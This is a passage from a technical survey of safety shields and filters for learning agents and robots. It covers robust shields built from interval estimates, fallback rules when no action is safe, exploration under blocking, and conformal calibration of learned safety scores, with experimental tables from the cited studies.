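The designer first computes β(s), the lowest risk of failure that the agent can guarantee from state s against the adversary. In a failure state, β is 1. Everywhere else,

$$\beta(s)=\min_{a}\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\beta(s'),$$

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of plausible probabilities for the next state. With intervals, the maximum is easy to find. The adversary puts as much probability as it can on the worst next state, then on the next worst, until the total is 1. The shield works like the one with a violation budget and exact probabilities, except that it uses the adversary's probabilities to average the new budgets.

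Suppose the delivery robot's engineers test both short cuts, 3% of the test runs end in a fall, and the detours are known to be free of risk. The operator still accepts a 5% risk per trip. Using a separate 95% interval for each short cut, the shield allows the following:

| Test runs per short cut | Falls | Upper end of the interval | How often the robot may take the first short cut | How often it may then take the second |
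|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 8.5% | on 59% of trips | never |
| 1,000 | 30 | 4.3% | always | 18% of the time |
| 10,000 | 300 | 3.4% | always | 51% of the time |
| risk known exactly | – | 3% | always | 69% of the time |

A policy now counts as safe only if it stays within the limit under every model in the set. As with exact probabilities, the shield admits no unsafe policy, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call being *sound*, and admits every safe one, which they call being *optimal*. The shield is also sound for the real system if the set contains that system's true probabilities, which it does with the chosen confidence.

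"Optimal" here means optimal relative to the uncertainty set. At the true risk of 3%, a robot can always take the first short cut and take the second 69% of the time without exceeding the limit, but the shield built from 1,000 test runs rejects this policy. A shield built from 100 test runs would also be optimal by this definition, even though it blocks far more.

The researchers also bound how much reward the agent can lose because the model is uncertain. Let η be the largest amount of probability that a plausible model can place differently from the true model in a single step, and let H be an upper bound on the expected number of steps until the run fails or becomes permanently safe. If a policy's risk in the real system equals the limit p, its risk in the worst plausible model is at most p + ηH.

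That may be too much for the shield, but the agent can repair the policy by flipping a coin before each run. With probability r, it follows a cautious policy whose worst-case risk is κ below the limit, and otherwise it follows the original one. The worst-case risk is then at most

$$(1-r)(p+\eta H)+r(p-\kappa),$$

which equals p when

$$r=\frac{\eta H}{\kappa+\eta H}.$$

If the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, the repaired policy loses at most 2Br. If the designer has computed β exactly, the shield allows this policy, so the best policy the shield allows also loses at most 2Br. As the intervals shrink, η goes to zero, and so does the loss.

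This proves that more data eventually removes the loss, but it gives little indication of how much data is enough. Take B = 1, H = 20 and κ = 0.02. If η is 1%, the bound on the loss is 1.82, and the largest possible loss is 2. If η is 0.01%, the bound is 0.18. H can also be very large. The general formula in the proof gives an H of 500,000 steps for a five-state system in which every possible transition has a probability of at least 10%.

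### Intervals against point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield in three simulated environments, with two versions of each. In one, the agent keeps a media buffer from running empty. In another, it crosses a grid with bombs, and in the third, it plays Pacman against one ghost. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, then trained an agent with the resulting shield. For comparison, they built one shield from the true probabilities and another from *point estimates*, which are the observed frequencies treated as the true probabilities.

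Agents behind the point-estimate shield often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently exceeded the permitted risk. Agents behind the robust shields stayed within that limit. With few samples, they failed much less often than allowed and earned less. As the samples grew, their rewards approached those of agents behind the shield that used the true probabilities.

The proof supports the safety result more strongly than the tests do. Each evaluation consisted of 15 episodes, and the researchers averaged over three random seeds. By the Clopper-Pearson formula, even 45 episodes without a failure show only that the risk is below about 7.9%, and this bound is higher than the 5% limit in the standard version of Pacman.

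Much of the effort goes into collecting the samples. The grid with bombs has 225 states and five actions, so 20,000 samples for each state-action pair come to 22.5 million. The researchers reduced the number by sampling only what matters for safety. In the Pacman game, for example, they left out the coins, which can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways but don't affect whether the ghost catches Pacman. Without the coins, the model has 4,624 states.

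A robust shield does not always reduce the reward. Galesloot and colleagues build theirs from a fixed dataset recorded by an existing policy, then use the same data to improve on that policy. They ran each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks, and the shield helped most when data was scarce. A learner with few samples easily overrates dangerous actions, and the shield blocks many of them. In their own, larger version of Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a better average than all unshielded runs at every dataset size.

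In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a grid with holes, the cost was easier to see. With small datasets, the shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The unshielded policies didn't reach it either, and they took unsafe actions. With larger datasets, the shielded policies did at least as well as the unshielded ones.

### When nothing is safe under every model

A rule that allows only actions that are safe under every model can end up allowing none. This happened to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues in a version of Pacman where his moves went wrong 10% of the time. The limit allowed the ghost to catch him in half of all runs, but with few samples the intervals were so wide that no policy could meet that limit against the adversary, so they could not build a robust shield. The same can happen with plenty of data if a disturbance stronger than the designer expected pushes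 the system out of the maximal safe set.

Galesloot and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem by assuming that every state has an action that meets the threshold. If the system is not yet running and can safely wait, its operator can leave it off and collect more data, but a car that is already moving needs some other rule.

One rule is to allow the least bad actions. Galesloot and colleagues' shield allows the safest available action and any other whose probability of staying safe is within κ of that action's, with κ between 1 and 5 percentage points in their benchmarks. Jansen and colleagues' relative threshold has the same effect. The agent can then keep acting, but without a safety guarantee, and the list of allowed actions doesn't show whether the safest one carries a 6% or a 90% risk. An operator would want the filter to report whenever it falls back on this rule.

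Another rule is to protect against all but the least likely or most extreme possibilities. Suppose the car is 10 m from the obstacle and already travelling at 8 m/s. It can stop in time only if the brakes slow it by at least 3.2 m/s², so it can't avoid a crash on ice. Full braking still prevents a crash on a wet or dry road, but a filter that makes no attempt to prevent one because the road might be icy would lose that chance.

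*Opportunistic Safety Outside the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) turns this idea into a general method for linear systems. In its car-following example, the disturbance is the acceleration of the vehicle ahead, which ranges from −1 to 1. In each state, the filter finds the largest fraction α of this range that it can still handle. At α = 0.6, for instance, it might keep the car safe against any acceleration from −0.2 to 1, so the car is safe as long as the vehicle ahead doesn't brake hard. Inside the maximal safe set, α is 1 and the filter gives the usual guarantee. The filter finds no workable α only in states where failure is certain even under the most favorable disturbance.

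The researchers tested the filter on simulated cars that started from 10,000 states outside the maximal safe set, each behind a vehicle with random acceleration. They compared it with an ordinary filter, which left the controller unfiltered wherever it had no safe action, and with a method that postpones failure for as long as possible. The new filter kept more cars safe than either, and kept them safe for longer. When the vehicle ahead accelerated and braked up to 5% harder than the designers had assumed, only the new filter kept any car safe for the whole run. Random driving ahead suits this filter because it relies on some luck, and a hostile driver could still have caused a crash. The filter also adds a dimension to the computation.

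When no action qualifies, the actions may be too dangerous, or they may not have been tested enough. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) gives the example of an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30% when the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks this action because it has not been tested enough to rule out a risk above the limit. It would also block an action with a risk between 25% and 30%, which the evidence shows is too dangerous. An *optimistic* shield uses the lower end of the interval, so it allows the first action, which might be acceptable.

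### A block also stops the evidence

A robust shield can block a safe action forever if the action has never been tested. Suppose the risk limit is 1% and an action's true risk is 0.1%. Before anyone has tried the action, the interval for its risk runs from 0 to 100%, so the shield blocks it. The agent then never takes the action, and the interval never shrinks. Brorholt and colleagues found in practice that a shield that learns only from the actions it allows can fail to improve for this reason.

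Someone could try the action on the real system, but the trials themselves can cause failures. If the true risk is 0.1% per trial, the 368 trials needed for certification have a 31% chance of producing at least one failure. If the true risk is 5%, the tester should expect about 18 failures, or fewer if they stop early.

Trying unsafe actions in a simulator avoids real damage. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use one to sample every action in every state, including actions too dangerous to try on a real machine. The confidence level then applies to the simulator, and the guarantee carries over to the machine only if the two behave alike.

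Old records can also provide data, but only about actions that were actually taken. In the experiments of Galesloot and colleagues, the existing policies chose actions at random at least half of the time, so the datasets contained varied behaviour. A careful human operator's logs would contain far less data about unusual actions, which are the actions for which a robust shield most needs data.

*Safe exploration* means collecting evidence through actions that are already known to be safe. It works when those actions also reveal something about the blocked ones. When the road surface is unknown, the car's worst-case limit is 4.47 m/s. Suppose the driver approaches at 4 m/s and, well before the obstacle, brakes fully for half a second. The speed falls to 3.5 m/s on ice and to 2 m/s on a wet road, and on a dry road the car stops. If the test shows that the road is wet, the filter can raise the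 limit to 8.94 m/s, as long as the surface is the same all the way to the obstacle. The slow test provides evidence about the faster, blocked speeds because the same physics of braking applies to both. In a table of separate probabilities for each state and action, trials of one entry give no information about the others, so every entry needs its own trials.

Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021) rely on such a connection in *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*. They assume that the next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and action, plus random noise, so each observation improves the estimate of the whole function. The filter changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping a margin from every safety limit, with one part of the margin for errors in the learned model and the other for the noise.

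The part for model errors shrinks to zero as data accumulates, roughly halving each time the amount of data quadruples. This requires *persistent excitation*, meaning that the states and actions in the data keep varying in every direction. Driving at a steady speed produces no data about the brakes, so a cautious driver whose actions are also limited by a conservative filter may never meet this condition.

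The part of the margin that covers noise remains, because a better model doesn't reduce disturbances such as wind. This part can be larger than necessary. With one state variable and a permitted risk of 5% per step, it is about 6.3 times the largest standard deviation the designer considers possible, although noise of the assumed kind stays within 2.3 standard deviations almost 98% of the time. Farokhi and colleagues reduce this part by also estimating the size of the noise from the data. Their guarantee applies only if some action satisfies the tightened limits, which is least likely at the start, when the margin is largest.

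### Shields that update while the agent learns

Brorholt and colleagues combine learning and shielding in a single loop. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. In the standard version, the loop works as follows:

1. The agent acts for 1,000 episodes, and the program counts where each action led.
2. From these counts, the program estimates an interval for each probability.
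3. It recomputes the shield, which allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a worst-case probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest one and any within one percentage point of it.
4. The agent continues behind the new shield.

The loop needs a way to test blocked actions, so at each step the agent has a 5% chance of ignoring the shield and picking at random from all actions. This happens about five times in a 100-step episode, so the shield does not guarantee safety during training. When the researchers limited the random choices to allowed actions, the agent stopped trying new actions once the shield had found an acceptable route, and so missed better routes in two of the five environments.

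In most environments, across 100 repetitions of each run, the adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations during training as a shield given the true probabilities. Before the first update, the robust shield mostly had to use its fallback rule because every action looked unsafe. After one or two updates, it rarely did, except in a task where an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random. In three environments, the first update made rewards drop for a while because the agent had to adapt to a very different shield.

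Updating the shield more often did not always help. The table gives the average reward of the final policy and the share of its episodes that were unsafe. In "antlion", an ant has to get past a predator, and in "gravity", a vehicle visits checkpoints near a gravity well.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94 (12.9% unsafe) | −10.74 (9.7%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
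| 500 | 14.99 (10.5%) | −10.46 (11.0%) | 2.95 (1.9%) |
| 1,000 | 14.89 (8.3%) | 5.27 (4.5%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 1,500 | 14.81 (7.8%) | 6.17 (3.7%) | 11.02 (3.5%) |
| 2,000 | 14.72 (7.0%) | 6.06 (4.0%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

Waiting longer made the aircraft safer, while the gravity task became more rewarding and mostly more dangerous. No setting was best everywhere.

The aircraft task also shows that a robust shield can make an agent less safe. The agent soon finds a mediocre route and flies it often, so the intervals along that route become narrow. Other routes keep wide intervals, so their worst cases look worse even if they are actually safer. The shield then keeps the agent on the mediocre route. Brorholt and colleagues report that an optimistic shield let the agent explore more states, except those that experience had shown to be unsafe.

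Better estimates don't help if the shield doesn't check far enough ahead. In another environment, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. With shields that checked at most 75 steps ahead, the final policy took the more rewarding road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With shields that checked 100 or more steps ahead, it took the safe road, and its average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

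### Starting permissive and tightening later

A shield can also begin by allowing everything. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) first let the agent explore freely. They then learn a model from its records, build a shield from the model and repeat the process, so restriction increases over time. In their experiments with slippery grids, the shields prevented many violations as the model improved. Ignorance at the start leads to failures with this method, whereas a robust shield causes false blocks. Such failures may be acceptable for a program in a simulator, but hardly for a robot near people.

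Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, also treat untried actions as safe, arguing that blocking them without evidence of danger would go against minimum interference. To limit the damage, their method groups situations that have led to similar results. If an action causes a crash in one situation, the shield can then block it across the whole group before the agent repeats the mistake. Very different situations can look alike early on, when there is little data, so the method groups two of them only if they share a long enough stretch of matching experience.

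They compared this shield with no shield and with *safe padding*, an earlier method that keeps the agent away from risky areas. In all seven tasks, the new shield led to the fewest training episodes with undesired events. In a car-racing task, it reduced them by about 77% compared with no shield and about 70% compared with safe padding. In a small grid with another robot, the reduction was much smaller, from an average of 6,996 episodes without a shield to 5,623. The final controllers trained with the new shield in that grid were also the least safe of the three, with 73% of test episodes free of undesired events, against 80% without a shield and 85% with safe padding. Waga and colleagues think the grouping probably blocked some useful exploration in that grid.

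Safe padding also shows how too much caution can leave an agent unprotected. It counts a state as safe only if every action there is safe. In many cases no action qualified as safe, and the agent then explored as if it had no shield.

### Hazards that come into view

Sometimes a robot can collect the evidence just by looking. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot whose dynamics are known but which has no map of the obstacles around it and can see them only within a short distance. The shield treats everything beyond that distance as an obstacle. As the robot moves and sees that an area is free, the shield lets it enter that area.

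This worst-case assumption barely restricts the robot because it can see much further than it can move in one step. In the experiments, it could see 1 unit in each direction and move at most about 0.05 units per step, so what lay out of sight hardly affected which actions were safe.

Computing a new shield at every step is difficult. Even the coarsest grid divided the visible area into 400 cells, which allows 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements of obstacles, too many to prepare for in advance. The researchers compute one shield per cell beforehand, as though that cell held the only obstacle in view. While the robot is running, the program combines the shields for the blocked cells and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. Those actions can still lead to a dead end, because a robot heading between two obstacles may be able to avoid one only by turning left and the other only by turning right. The program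 therefore also removes any action that could lead to such a dead end, and repeats this until no such actions remain.

On 70 random navigation problems, the method was up to five times faster than computing each shield from scratch, and the robot never hit an obstacle. An update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, but the robot was modeled as making a new decision every tenth of a second, so many updates would come too late in real time. In some simulations, the robot also got stuck.

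## What does conformal calibration guarantee about the actions a filter allows?

A robust shield needs many trials of every action in every state. A robot that steers by camera can't get these because it rarely receives the same image twice. It usually relies instead on a learned *score*, a number from a neural network that should be high for dangerous actions and low for safe ones. Inspecting the network doesn't reveal how often the score is wrong. *Conformal calibration* uses the scores of held-out examples to set the threshold for blocking an action, which bounds an error rate no matter how poor the score is. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing the underlying statistics in the late 1990s.

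### A threshold from 99 hazards

Call an unsafe action, together with the situation in which it comes up, a *hazard*. The designer proceeds as follows:

1. Train the score, then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect n hazards that played no part in the training and compute their scores.
3. Choose δ, the acceptable probability of allowing a hazard, and round δ(n + 1) down to a whole number k.
4. Take the k-th smallest of the n scores as the threshold τ.
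5. Refuse every action that scores τ or higher and allow the rest.

With 99 hazards and δ = 5%, k is 0.05 · 100 = 5. If the five lowest scores are 0.11, 0.18, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.33, the threshold is 0.33, and the filter would have allowed four of the 99 calibration hazards.

The proof needs one assumption, *exchangeability*. If someone shuffled the 99 calibration hazards together with the next hazard the filter meets, every order would have to be equally probable. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. The new hazard is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The filter allows it only if its score is below the fifth smallest calibration score, in which case it must be among the lowest five of all 100. The probability of that is 5/100. In general,

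$$P(s_{n+1}<\tau)\le\frac{k}{n+1}\le\delta,$$

where s with index n + 1 is the score of the new hazard. Ties can only lower the probability, because the filter refuses at the threshold.

The same calculation shows that a 5% limit requires at least 19 hazards. With 19, k is 0.05 · 20 = 1, so the threshold is the lowest score, and a new hazard falls below it with probability 1/20. With 18, even a threshold at the lowest score lets a new hazard through with probability 1/19, or about 5.3%, so the filter could meet the limit only by refusing every action. A 1% limit requires at least 99 hazards, and a 0.1% limit at least 999.

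*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to warning systems and shows how having too few hazards to calibrate on leads to false alarms. If a rule uses only the order of the scores and has to work for every source of data, it raises a false alarm in at least 1 − (1 + T)ε of safe situations, where T is the number of hazards and ε is the permitted miss rate. With nine hazards and a 5% limit, that is at least half of them. For example, a filter could meet the limit by flipping a coin. On heads it refuses everything, and on tails it uses the lowest of the nine scores as its threshold, which lets a hazard through one time in ten, so it misses 5% of hazards overall.

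### What the 5% is an average of

Conformal calibration needs only 19 examples because its 5% limit on missed hazards is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new hazards. This guarantee is weaker than one about a given filter. To check with 95% confidence that a given filter misses at most 5% of hazards, a designer would need 59 examples, even if the filter caught all 59.

Suppose a thousand firms each calibrate a filter with their own 19 hazards. The filters allow 5% of new hazards on average, but about 38% of the filters allow more than that. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, give the general distribution of a filter's miss rate, the share of new hazards it allows. With 99 hazards, the miss rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and it exceeds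 5% for about 44% of calibration sets. A firm that wants 95% confidence that its own filter's miss rate is at most 5% can set the threshold at the second smallest of its 99 scores instead of the fifth smallest, but the filter will then block more safe actions.

The bound also averages over situations. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions can be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, if 10% of a robot's hazards occur at night, a filter can allow half of the nighttime hazards and none of the daytime ones and still meet a 5% limit.

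A designer can protect conditions chosen in advance, such as day and night, by calibrating separately for each. With a 5% limit, this takes at least 19 hazards per condition. To protect every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, including groups nobody has thought of, it is enough to lower the overall limit to 0.5%, which is 10% of 5%. Barber and colleagues prove, for prediction intervals, that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the data. If the guarantee has to hold for each case, the intervals generally become infinitely long on average, and the equivalent for a filter would be to refuse nearly everything.

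The bound also does not limit the share of *allowed* actions that are unsafe. Suppose a controller proposes 900 safe actions and 100 hazards, and the filter allows 700 of the safe actions and five of the hazards. About 0.7% of the allowed actions are then unsafe. If another controller proposes 100 safe actions and 900 hazards, and the filter allows each kind at the same rates, about 78 safe actions and 45 hazards get through, so about 37% of the allowed actions are unsafe. The bound is therefore a different requirement from the high-probability rule, which requires each allowed action to be safe with a given probability.

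Finally, the limit applies to one hazard at a time, not to a whole run, and misses can cluster. Luo and colleagues think this matters little to a driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet.

### The same misses with very different false blocks

The proof holds whatever the score measures. Luo and colleagues tested this with warnings for a robot that picks up objects, using a network's prediction of whether each grasp would succeed. With misses limited to 5% of failed grasps, the system missed 5% of them and raised a false alarm for 11% of the successful ones. When they replaced the predictions with random numbers, misses stayed within the limit, but false alarms rose to 90–95%, depending on the limit. A random score is as likely to be low for a hazard as for a safe action, so a filter using one that allows only 5% of hazards also allows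 only 5% of safe actions.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports a milder version of this on a real robot arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and the filter had to prevent spills. The score came from a *world model*, a network trained to predict the robot's next sensor readings. One version used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper. The researchers calibrated both on 50 spills with a limit of 12%, so each threshold was the sixth smallest score.

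The camera-only model had often predicted low probabilities for spills, so its filter needed a very low threshold. It blocked any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch had a threshold of 24%. With a full bottle, the arm spilled rice in 14% of 50 trials under each filter. With an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed pouring in 18% of 50 trials and the filter with touch allowed it in 60%.

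Calibration also does not change the backup. In another of their experiments, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. The camera-only filter had learned a poor backup, which failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. A better threshold would not have helped, because the filter had not learned a reliable way to recover.

### Calibrating on safe actions or on harm

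A designer can instead calibrate on 99 *safe* actions and block only what scores above the fifth largest of their scores. By the same argument about ranks, the filter then blocks a new safe action with probability at most 5%, but this doesn't limit how often it allows hazards. With a random score, it would allow 95% of them. When an action's safety is uncertain, this calibration favours allowing it, whereas calibrating on hazards favours blocking it. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots controlled by a network that reads images and instructions, sets its threshold from successful runs in this way.

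Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, limit both missed failures and false alarms for the same kind of robot. They test candidate thresholds on successful and failed robot runs and keep only those that meet both limits with high confidence. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes before the failure. If the score predicts failure poorly, there may be no threshold that passes. When their method certified a threshold, both limits held in every run of the experiment, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for earlier detectors. On tasks absent from the calibration data, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the runs with a certified threshold, compared with 0% to 21% for the earlier detectors.

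All these methods count a scratch and a fatal crash as one miss each. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the count with a loss L that can reflect how bad each outcome is, up to a maximum B. For a filter, their rule is to pick the most permissive threshold for which

$$\frac{L_1(\tau)+\dots+L_n(\tau)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where α is the acceptable average loss. The extra B stands for the next hazard, whose loss nobody knows yet. With 99 hazards, B = 1 and α = 0.05, the calibration losses may add up to 4. If every miss costs 1, the filter may allow four calibration hazards, exactly as before. If every miss costs only 0.1, it may allow 40.

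The method's average loss is only slightly below the permitted limit. In a test on gut images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp tissue missed and calibrated on 1,000 images. The average share missed was 9.87%.

Their proof requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. This condition fails when refusing can itself do harm, as with the car that has a lorry close behind it. Without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This is useful only if the original loss nearly satisfies the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two steps. The condition makes the chosen threshold stable when one example is added or removed, and this stability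 is enough to control the risk. The guarantee can therefore extend to other losses for which the choice is stable.

### When safe and unsafe situations look alike

The false blocks in the rice experiment came from missing information. A network can also discard information that its camera recorded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many false blocks a filter must make because of this loss.

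A world model contains an *encoder*, which compresses each observation into a list of numbers called its *latent*. Engineers usually train the encoder to make the next latent predictable, and it can do this well while dropping details that matter for safety. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent, any filter that uses only the latent and the proposed action makes the same decision in both, however good its classifier is.

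In real data, almost no two latents are identical, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and similar actions into *cells*. They define the *overlap* as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose a dataset has 100 safe actions and ten hazards in three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

The overlap is 40%, because 40 of the 100 safe actions are in cells B and C. A filter that makes one decision per cell and allows none of the recorded hazards has to refuse every action in both cells, including the 40 safe ones.

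The same proof works in general. To miss no hazards in the data, the filter must refuse every cell that contains one. Since it makes one decision per cell, it also refuses every safe action in those cells, and these are the actions the overlap counts. A filter that refuses only those cells therefore refuses as few safe actions as possible. So for fixed data and fixed cells, an exact least restrictive filter again exists.

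The minimum is very sensitive to rare hazards. If the designer accepted the single miss in cell B, the share of safe actions refused would fall from 40% to 10%. The minimum also depends on cell size. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero, so comparisons are of little use unless the cells are the same size.

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs that other researchers had proposed:

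- The *planner latent* comes from a world model trained without safety labels. A classifier trained with the labels sits on top of it.
- The *jointly trained latent* comes from a world model that also learned to predict the safety labels.
- The *safety latent* comes from a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels, while the planner keeps using the original world model.

They tested the designs in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner steered a ball to a goal. In each episode, a block stood in one of seven places. The encoders received the ball's position and velocity directly, but the block was visible only in the camera images. Each action consisted of five pushes, and if the filter rejected an action, the ball braked. An action counted as hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed.

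The data came from 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and 16.8% of the recorded actions were hazards. For calibration, the researchers drew one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes. At δ = 2%, k is 0.02 · 599 rounded down, so the threshold was the 11th smallest score. The deployed filters used a trained classifier as the score, and their decisions could vary within a cell. The researchers also built 600 *scene pairs*. The two scenes in a pair had the same ball, goal and action, but the block was in a different position, so that the action was safe in one scene and a hazard in the other.

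| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with 50 groups of latents | 97–100% | 100% | 52–54% |
| Overlap with 100 groups | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Overlap with 200 groups | 84–86% | 78–81% | 37% |
| Hazards allowed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block allowed | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
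| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |

All three filters allowed about 2% of hazards, as the theory predicts, but the one on the safety latent refused about half as many safe actions as the others. The planner latent contained no information about the block, so both scenes of every pair fell into the same cell. Its filter refused both in 484 pairs and allowed both in 116. This filter met the 2% limit overall but allowed 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused.

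The safety latent's advantage was largest at strict limits. At δ = 0.2%, its filter refused 28% of safe actions, while the other two filters refused about 65%. At δ = 20%, all three refused about 4%.

These refusal rates depend on how hard the classifier's task is as well as on how much information was lost. When the same kind of classifier received the exact positions and velocity of the ball and the block, it refused 25.9% of safe actions at δ = 2%, more than with the safety latent. The exact state contains everything relevant, so the safety latent must also have made the classifier's task easier. The overlap greatly overstates what a calibrated filter has to refuse. For the planner latent with 100 groups, the overlap was at least 96%, but the calibrated filter refused only 30.2% of safe actions.

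Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter for 150 episodes. The goal was reachable in 109 of them, and the first two columns below refer to those.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Stopped without reaching it | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
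| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety latent, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer collisions. It also made more wall contacts than with the other filters, so part of its success may come from taking more risk. The safety latent's filter was the only one in this test to use a classifier trained together with its encoder. The 2% bound doesn't strictly cover any of these runs, because the calibration hazards came from random actions and the planner's actions are not random. The results come from one maze and one world model.

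### When the filter changes its own data

Even if the calibration data come from the right controller, the new threshold changes what the system does next. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a conformal threshold is valid only for the policy that produced its data, so its method adds a margin after each update for how far the scores may have shifted. Other people and machines may also react to the change. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), a robot becomes more cautious after calibration and the agents around it respond, so the paper looks for a safety margin at which they stop adjusting to each other.

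Tabbara and colleagues saw the problem in a simulated highway, where a car had to overtake another and avoid oncoming traffic. They trained five networks to estimate how safe each state was, each with its own backup policy. Calibration corrected for how much each network overestimated safety, and a larger correction made the filter switch to the backup earlier. With the largest correction, the backup often took over in unfamiliar states far from any danger, and 22% of runs ended in a violation, compared with 2% for the smallest correction. More caution can therefore cause more failures, which conformal risk control assumes cannot happen.

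To fix this, they test the finished filter again by running it from N new starting states and counting the failures, k. The next run stays safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1), averaged over the possible sets of test runs. They also tried an *ensemble*, which allows the controller's action if at least one of the five calibrated networks rates it as safe. If none does, the backup of the network with the highest calibrated safety estimate takes over.

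In 50 trials, the ensemble had violations in 4% of runs, compared with 2% for the best single network, an average of 8% across the five networks, and 46% for the controller without a filter. The ensemble thus nearly matched its best member without anyone needing to know which one it was. Two failures in 50 runs would certify a success rate of 48/51, or about 94%. For this particular filter, the data rule out only failure rates above about 12% with 95% confidence.

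*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the shift in advance. An agent has a trusted old policy and a new one that is expected to earn more reward but is untested. The designer knows how often each policy would choose each action, so records from the old policy can be reweighted to estimate the new one's risk. If the new policy would choose an action three times as often as the old one, each record of that action counts three times. The method limits this ratio to a number β and looks for the largest β at which the estimated risk, with a safety margin, is acceptable at that value and at every smaller one. A small β keeps the agent close to its old behaviour. The guarantee assumes that the environment responds as before, so it wouldn't cover cases where other agents react to a more cautious robot.

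### Adjusting the threshold while the system runs

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, give up exchangeability and bound a long-run average instead. At each step, a network estimates how safe the next action is. The filter subtracts an allowance for error based on the network's past overestimates, and it switches to the backup if the result is too low. One step later, the program checks whether the overestimate exceeded the allowance. If so, err is 1, and otherwise it is 0. It then updates the error rate on which the next allowance is based:

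$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

With a target α of 20% and λ = 0.05, each error lowers the working rate by 4 percentage points, which makes the filter more cautious, and each step without an error raises it by 1 point. These changes balance when one step in five is an error. The working rate can't drift indefinitely, because once it is low enough, the allowance becomes infinite and no error can occur. If the working rate starts at 20%, the average error rate is therefore guaranteed to be within 1.7 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps, whatever happens. After 100 steps, it is only guaranteed to be within 17 points.

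The program measures error by comparing the network's estimate with a later estimate from the same network, because it never observes the true safety of the state. If the network consistently mistakes a dangerous area for a safe one, the program may therefore record no errors there.

The experiment tested the filter on a simulated car that drove to a series of goals among obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, and "unsafe" again means unsafe according to the network.

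| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the backup | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 40% | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, α = 20% | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 10% | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

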